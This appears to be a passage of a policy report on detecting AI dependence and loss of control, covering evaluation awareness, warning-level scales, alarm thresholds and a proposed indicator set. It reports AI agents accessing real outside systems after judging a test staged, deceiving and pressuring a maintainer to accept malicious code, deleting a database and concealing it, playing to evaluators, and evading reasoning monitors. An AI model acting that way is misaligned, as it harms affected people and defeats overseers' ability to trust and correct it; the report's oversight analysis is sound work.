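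A current example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the system card, which is the safety report that accompanies the model, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. The improvement may reflect better behaviour, more frequent recognition that the workplace was simulated, or both. These two results can't show how much each contributed.

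Testers could report the rate separately for runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test. They would have to judge this from the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model might therefore recognise a test without showing it.

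Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several cases of this in ordinary use, including one in which Google's Gemini treated a genuine request as a test and adjusted its answer to make a better impression.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a more serious example, from Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions had said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured. In one run, Claude noted in its reasoning that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead.

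Awareness of being tested made models more careful in OpenAI's tests, but believing it was in a simulation made one model less careful in Anthropic's, presumably because the purpose of the exercise was to break into systems. A government therefore can't assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests by some fixed amount.

Reports from ordinary use don't have this weakness, which is one of the main arguments for the Observatory. The two methods work best together. If incidents per use rose in companies' logs while test results kept improving, a regulator would have good reason to doubt the tests.

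### Other traces a government could watch

Social media posts are only one public source. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and human rights investigations about how outsiders might detect a loss of control. They list 12 observable traces and rate how feasible each is to collect and how useful it would be. These seven show the range:

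| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of AI ignoring instructions or manipulating people | High | High |
| AI doing far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections to outside systems, or copies appearing on them | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Budgets, purchases and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
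| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The traffic is useful because most advanced models run on the computers of a few cloud providers. An agent that escaped its operators' control would still need a model to function, so it might have to keep sending requests to one of those providers. An agent running entirely on a private computer would send no such requests, and Bollinger and colleagues expect outside observers to see less as more agents run that way.

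According to Bollinger and colleagues, current AI systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities they would need to escape. They prioritize detecting legitimately installed agents that gradually exceed their intended role, because an agent can do this without any new technical ability. Signs of the problem would appear as much in how people respond to the agent as in what it does, so a seeded-error test, which checks whether people catch planted errors, might detect it sooner than a network monitor.

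Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders can pursue their three priority methods without the cooperation of AI companies or security agencies. This seems too optimistic for network traffic and copying, since cloud providers hold much of the data, and they rate one of these traces in their table as hard to collect without regulatory access. They accept that public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their ratings are expert judgements that nobody has tested on a real case. The proposal is more convincing as a list of what a regulator should ask for than as a ready-to-use monitoring system.

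### Which warning level the evidence supports

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels, similar to the ones governments use for terrorism. It would help fill the gap that Somani and colleagues identified, the lack of clear thresholds for an emergency response. The table shortens the criteria and compares them with the evidence:

| Level | Main criteria | Does the evidence fit? |
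|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use | No, there are many |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | No, some come from real use |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about one indicator | Yes, if hundreds of incidents can count as isolated |
| 3, high | Multiple incidents in real use with consistent patterns; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication | Arguably yes |
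| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm | In part |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale | No |

The authors take no position on which level the world had reached in February 2026. In August, their institute rated that summer's incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2.

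The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) own description of one case suggests a higher level. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to deceive and pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the test's organisers reported no harm. IST matched the case to unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in a single case meet one of the criteria for Level 4, and two in the same system meet one of those for Level 3.

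Level 2 might still be right if a case has to meet all the criteria for a higher level. The schema separates some criteria with semicolons and others with "and/or", so it isn't clear how many are necessary. The case of the coding agent that deleted the database in 2025 matched three indicators, involved concealment and caused measurable harm, but it was not widespread. The world had therefore reached Level 4 before the institute published its scale if any one criterion is enough, but not if all are necessary.

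The boundary between testing and real use is also unclear. The summer's incidents began in tests, which points to Level 1, but the agents reached real systems and people. The institute treated them as incidents in real use, though another analyst could reasonably classify them as tests that went wrong.

The words "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread" are the hardest to apply because the criteria contain no rates, so the same rate could justify two different levels. Anthropic's six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, seem isolated. But if agents misbehaved at that rate in ten million runs a day, there would be more than 400 cases daily, which could be considered widespread. Anthropic's figure comes from tests and may not apply to ordinary use.

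The Observatory's incidents raise the same problem, and no rate is available for them. Its 698 cases are multiple, and many follow consistent patterns, such as coding agents making changes that their users had forbidden, so they seem to meet a criterion for Level 3. But if users ran agents billions of times in those five months, someone could call the same behaviour sporadic, the schema's word for Level 2.

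The criteria also do not limit how long an incident counts, so incidents accumulate and the level can rise but hardly ever fall, even if agents become much safer. A government that adopted the scale would need to decide whether an incident from 2025 still counts in 2028.

Waiting for clearer evidence also carries risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems concerned may already be in large-scale use and may act faster than people can respond. Verma, one of those colleagues, argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

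## Thresholds, false alarms and a minimum indicator set

An indicator becomes a warning when it crosses a threshold that someone has linked to an action, such as inspecting a hospital or suspending an AI agent. A lower threshold catches more problems, and catches them earlier, but causes more false alarms. The scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 does not settle where to set the threshold, because its criteria contain no rates. Before setting one, a government has to work out how likely a single alarm is to indicate a real problem.

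### What one alarm tells a government

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of real problems that set it off. Its false alarm rate is the share of cases without a problem that set it off. The probability that an alarm is real depends on both rates and on the prior, which is how common the problem was to begin with.

Suppose a country has 1,000 critical services, and 50 of them (5 percent) could not manage without AI. An indicator with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 40 of the 50. If its false alarm rate is 10 percent, it also flags 95 of the 950 sound services. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

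*P(problem | alarm) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)*

*= 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30*

Here *p* is the prior, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false alarm rate. The alarm is more likely to be false than real, but it raises the probability of a problem sixfold. The absence of an alarm lowers that probability, since only 10 of the 865 services without an alarm are dependent, or about 1.2 percent.

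The prior probability matters as much as the quality of the indicator. The same alarm would raise a prior of 1 percent to only about 7 percent, but a prior of 20 percent to 67 percent. This is a good reason to start with critical services that use AI heavily, where dependence is more likely.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely loss of control is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that decision-makers should treat the worst case as a security priority even if its probability is only 5 percent. That figure is a level of risk they think would justify action, not an estimate of the actual risk.

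### When two alarms count as one

A second alarm can add a lot of information or none, depending on whether the two indicators are independent. Here, that means a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true of their correct alarms. Two independent indicators as good as the one above would both flag 32 of the 50 dependent services but only about 9.5 of the 950 sound ones. When both flag a service, the probability that it is dependent is about 77 percent. If the two indicators always flag the same 135 services, the probability stays at 30 percent.

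Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Suppose the second indicator also goes off for half of the first's false alarms and nine in ten of its true ones. Two alarms then raise the probability to about 43 percent.

Several sources of data on AI incidents are linked. News of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could have raised the counts of both the OECD's monitor and the Loss of Control Observatory. An official who treated the two increases as separate alarms would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

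Indicators that rely on the same company's data can all miss the same event. A developer's incident reports and its published safety statistics may both come from its logs, so if an escape isn't logged, neither will show it. An alarm from the developer's logs and another from a cloud provider's traffic records would be stronger evidence than two alarms from the logs, because an error in one source would rarely cause the same error in the other. A government should therefore record where the data for each indicator come from, and count alarms from the same source as one.

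A briefing should also report the independent indicators that haven't triggered an alarm, because listing only those that have would exaggerate the danger. If only one of the two indicators in the example triggers an alarm, the probability of a problem is only about 9 percent.

### How financial early-warning systems set thresholds

Economists have faced this problem for decades. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed monitoring several indicators that behave unusually before a currency crisis. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals a possible crisis within 24 months. They set the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises.

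The usual way to strike that balance is the noise-to-signal ratio. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, sorts monthly readings into four groups: alarms followed by a crisis (*A*), alarms not followed by one (*B*), silence before a crisis (*C*) and silence with no crisis (*D*). The ratio is

*[B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]*

which is the false alarm rate divided by the sensitivity. A perfect indicator has a ratio of 0, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 or more is useless. The indicator in the example above has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125. Analysts try many thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest ratio.

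A low ratio doesn't guarantee that an indicator warns of most crises. In Edison's data, the real exchange rate had the lowest ratio of any indicator but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it warned of at least once. It gave many correct signals before some crises and none before others.

The thresholds also differ between countries. An indicator might give a warning when it reaches the most extreme tenth of a country's own past readings. By that rule, a 25 percent fall in foreign reserves would be a warning in South Korea or Thailand but not in Mexico. Thresholds for AI would likewise need to differ between services.

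Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested whether three models designed before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts. The best was based on the method of Kaminsky and her co-authors. With an alarm whenever it put the probability of a crisis above 25 percent, its monthly readings turned out like this:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis |
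|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The model raised an alarm for 25 percent of the readings that preceded a crisis, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. A crisis followed the other 37 percent, compared with 24 percent of the readings that raised no alarm, so the model was only slightly better than guessing. Raising the cutoff to 50 percent left only one false alarm, but the model then flagged just 5 of the 122 pre-crisis readings.

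Berg and Pattillo explain that a model can fit past crises and still fail, because with few crises and many possible indicators, researchers who search long enough will find some that match by luck. Staff of the International Monetary Fund began tracking several such models in 1999, with mixed results. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two private-sector models with short horizons generally did poorly.

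Indicators of banking crises have a better record. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of a country's private debt to its yearly output, minus the long-term trend of that ratio. If the ratio is 160 percent and the trend is 150, the gap is 10 percentage points. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann looked for the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that would have caught at least two thirds of past crises. They found a threshold of 9 percentage points, which the gap had crossed before 80 percent of 30 crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.26. After a breach, the chance of a crisis within three years was roughly 50 percent.

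Combining different kinds of data helped. An indicator based on the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments had a ratio of 0.22, which fell to 0.12 when an alarm also required unusually high house prices. But Aldasoro and colleagues chose these thresholds using the same crises they measured them on, so new crises would be a harder test.

A good indicator also has no effect if authorities don't act on it. Under international guidance, bank regulators should require no extra capital when the credit gap is below 2 percentage points, and raise the requirement steadily to 2.5 percent when the gap reaches 10. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) calculates that if European regulators had followed this rule before the 2007–2008 crisis, banks would have held about €289 billion more capital. Governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions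 afterwards. Yet European authorities have not followed the rule since it became available in 2014.

The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that require banks to hold some extra capital even in normal times, or are preparing to, partly because regulators may not recognise a risk in time. The equivalent for AI would be to keep enough staff practised at running each critical function without it, whatever the indicators show.

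### Setting thresholds without past crises

Economists can test their indicators on dozens of crises, but there is no confirmed case of a permanent loss of control over AI, so *A + C* in the formula is zero and nobody can calculate the sensitivity. Even a few cases would give only a rough estimate. If an indicator caught four out of five, its measured sensitivity would be 80 percent, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. Old data also become less relevant as conditions change, and AI changes faster than banking.

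Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem when they tried the resilience framework from *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* on Australia. They had no ideal level of resilience to compare Australia with and no comparable scores for other countries, so they found it hard to judge whether its results were good enough. They did not attempt an overall score.

A government can calibrate indicators of dependence against the results of fallback drills instead of past crises. Suppose it runs drills at 100 services, and 20 fail to restore acceptable service in time. If a cheaper indicator had flagged 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, its sensitivity would be 80 percent and its false alarm rate 10 percent.

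Exercises are less conclusive for loss of control, because their designers can only include dangers they have thought of. But exercises can still show whether anyone would respond to an alarm. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers regularly rehearse their plans for escalating an incident. Tkeshelashvili's institute ran two simulated incidents and found a gap in participants' understanding of what a loss of control could lead to.

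A government can base thresholds on what a service needs instead of on past data. If the public can tolerate 10 minutes of reduced ambulance dispatch, a drill that takes 20 minutes to restore full dispatch is a failure, however common that result is. The government should write down the threshold and the planned response before it sees the data. Otherwise, officials who dislike a result can easily decide that the threshold was too strict.

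The right threshold also depends on the cost of the response. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worthwhile once the probability of that loss exceeds 10 percent. A $5 million precaution against the same loss is worthwhile only above 50 percent. In the example above, one alarm would justify the $1 million precaution, and two independent alarms would justify even the $5 million one.

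**Expert elicitation** is a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates. They should answer separately before discussing their reasons, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the rest. The government can test their judgement on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many services will fail the next round of drills. It should also keep the full range of estimates, because an average would hide disagreement. If the experts' priors run from 1 to 20 percent, the same alarm could imply a probability anywhere from 7 to 67 percent.

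### How a target distorts a measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. People often make real improvements at first, but they may also find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more employees tried the assistant, but their query counts bunched at 200, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90 percent of the decline. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7 percent.

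Counting queries to measure AI adoption at one company would have greatly overestimated the useful work done with it. Indicators of dependence can be gamed in similar ways. A hospital could hide its dependence by sending only its best radiologists to a test without AI, unless examiners chose the staff at random.

Acting on a warning can also make an indicator look less accurate than it is. Berg and Pattillo point out that a successful early-warning system might stop working after publication, because authorities act on its warnings and avoid the crises. Similarly, if a hospital retrains its staff after an alarm and then copes well with an outage, the alarm will look false in the records. The monitor should therefore record what people did after each alarm.

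### One score or a panel of readings

A composite score is easier to understand than ten separate readings, and it can put pressure on poor performers. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared UK countries that shared a target of reaching 75 percent of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. England was the only country to meet the target, and the only one to make it part of a published rating of zero to three stars. Managers of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Scotland published detailed statistics on its hospitals but deliberately avoided ranking them, and staff rarely used the data.

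Bevan and Hamblin also examine evidence of gaming in England, so its success may be partly illusory. A composite with a good average can also hide a serious weakness.

New York's reports on heart surgery show how indicators can get attention without being combined into a single score. The reports give death rates for hospitals and surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and identify outliers without ranking the rest. Hospitals named as poor performers took action, while most others largely ignored the data. The reports may also have given surgeons a reason to turn away patients who were harder to treat. A state could likewise report each AI indicator separately and name the services that breach a threshold, though for security it might name them only to their regulator.

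Adding indicators to a panel produces more false alarms. With ten independent indicators that each have a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a sound service has a 65 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm. The chance of two or more is 26 percent, and the chance of three or more is 7 percent. One alarm should therefore lead to an inexpensive check, and costly action should usually require several alarms from different sources.

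Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, already uses a panel of 16 indicators when it decides how much extra capital banks need. Its *Details about the Countercyclical Capital Buffer (CCyB)* reports that two of them had reached a critical value, which the regulator considered insufficient for action. If each indicator had a false alarm rate of 10 percent, an average of 1.6 would give false alarms even in a healthy banking system. The regulator also publishes its reasons, so others can question its judgement.

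### A minimum set of indicators

The ten indicators below cover both dependence and loss of control. All the triggers are proposals that nobody has tested.

| Indicator | Data source | Power needed | Frequency | Proposed trigger | Main way it misleads | Collected now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Supervised tests in critical functions | Choose staff at random and test them | Yearly | 10% below baseline, or below the minimum safe score | Weaker staff miss the test | For airline pilots; elsewhere mainly in research |
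| Staff able to take over | Rosters and recent AI-free test results | Inspect staffing records | Quarterly | Any shift with too few people for minimum service | Test results go out of date | No known national series |
| Catch rate | Errors planted among AI outputs | Plant errors in live work | Quarterly | Below 80%, or more than 5% of correct outputs changed | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones | For airport screeners; no known series for AI decisions |
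| High-stakes actions without approval | Agents' permissions and logs | Inspect operators' systems | Quarterly | Any irreversible action that an agent can take alone without formal authorisation | People approve actions without reading them | No known national series |
| Time to restore service | Unannounced fallback drills | Order drills | Yearly | Longer than the public can tolerate | Short drills hide exhaustion and backlogs | No known national series |
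| Model-level concentration | Register of models behind critical functions | Make operators and vendors name their suppliers | Quarterly | One model has over 40% of the total weight | Products share components nobody has registered | Partly, in finance |
| Switching time | Timed trials with a backup model | Require trials | Yearly | Longer than the public can tolerate | The backup may be overloaded in a real outage | Rarely, even in finance |
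| Incident rate per use | Incident reports and usage by sector | Make companies report both | Quarterly | Doubles in a year | Reporting habits change | Counts, yes; companies hold most usage data |
| Serious cases of AI acting against instructions | Developers' logs | Inspect logs and require companies to keep them | Monthly; the worst cases at once | Rate per million runs doubles, or any agent resists shutdown | Companies that look harder find more | Partly, by companies, METR and the Loss of Control Observatory |
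| Time from incident to discovery | Dates in incident reports | Require both dates | Quarterly | Median above one week | Undiscovered incidents are missing | Only for individual cases |

The weight in the concentration trigger is daily harm multiplied by switching time. The triggers for restoring service and switching models follow from what each function needs, so they are easier to defend than round numbers such as 80 or 40 percent. A government should revise the round numbers after the first year of drills.

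A trigger also needs a large enough sample. Suppose an office plants 50 errors and uses the 80 percent trigger for the catch rate. If its reviewers really catch 85 percent of errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 12 percent. If they catch only 75 percent, the chance of detecting the shortfall is about 74 percent. With 200 planted errors, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2 percent and the chance of detection rises to about 94 percent.

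Most of the powers in the table apply to the organisations that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. A regulator that can demand documents from OpenAI or Google can't necessarily order a hospital to operate without AI for a day. New laws would need to cover the operators of critical functions, including private operators, and the vendors between them and the developers.

If a government can't start everything at once, it should probably begin with the register of models, because the register shows where drills and tests would be most useful. It should also measure unaided skill early, to get a baseline.

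### What it would cost

Drills are likely to be the largest expense, since they take staff time and slow down services. If each drill cost $40,000, drilling all 1,000 critical services every year would cost $40 million, four times the yearly budget of the American AI standards centre.

Using a cheaper indicator to choose which services to drill can reduce the cost. In the opening example, an indicator flags 135 of 1,000 services, including 40 of the 50 that are dependent. Drilling only the flagged services would find those 40 and cost $5.4 million. The government should also drill a random sample of the others to estimate how many dependent services the indicator missed. It might drill every ambulance service, flagged or not, because missing even one that is dependent could do too much harm.

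A government also has to account for what monitoring takes away from other work. A hospital that spends ten days a year on tests and forms has less time for patients. Combining tests would help, since a single fallback drill could measure both how well staff work without AI and how long it takes to restore service.

### Who should run the monitoring

A ministry that promotes AI would be a poor choice. If it has promised that AI will make public services faster, it has a reason to avoid drills that slow them down and to explain away bad results. The hospitals and agencies in the programme may also hesitate to report problems to the ministry that funds their AI projects.

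Some evidence from banking suggests that a supervisor's funding can affect its decisions. Döme and Sigmund found that how a country funds its banking supervision was one of the main influences on how much extra capital European authorities required banks to hold, while the credit gap, which was supposed to guide the decision, was not. This is a reason to settle an AI monitor's funding before its first difficult decision, though the study doesn't show that any particular source of money would make the monitor more honest.

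A national audit office or statistical agency might be a good place to put the monitor, since many already publish figures that embarrass ministers. The monitor would need a budget fixed for several years, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss, and the right to publish without their approval. It should not depend on AI companies for money or free computing power. If it decides not to act on a trigger, it should publish its reasons, as the Austrian regulator does.

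An independent monitor might design unrealistic tests if it had no help from ministries, which know how their services work, or from AI companies, which know their models. It could borrow specialists from both but have its own staff set the thresholds and make the final judgement.

### When the monitor itself relies on AI

No team of officials could read millions of agent logs, so the monitor would have to use AI for some of its work, as the OECD's incident monitor and the Loss of Control Observatory already do.

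A monitor that uses the same model as the agents it watches may share their errors and classify a harmful action as normal. It might also recognise the model's own work and judge it too leniently. A model from another developer could check some of the logs, but models from different companies share many errors, so people would still have to read a sample.

That sample should include randomly chosen logs that the AI has dismissed. Suppose the AI dismisses 100,000 logs, and staff read 300 of them and find no serious cases. They can then be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the dismissed logs contain serious cases, but that could still be nearly 1,000 logs. If they read 3,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 100. Staff could also plant known serious cases to see whether the AI finds them.

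The monitor should also keep its model fixed, preferably by running an open-weight model on its own computers, and compare the two versions side by side before switching to a new one.

The monitor may also lose its AI in the same outage that disrupts the services it is watching. It therefore needs a telephone line for urgent reports, a copy of the register that people can search without AI, and enough staff who can assess an incident without it. It should test these in its own fallback drills.
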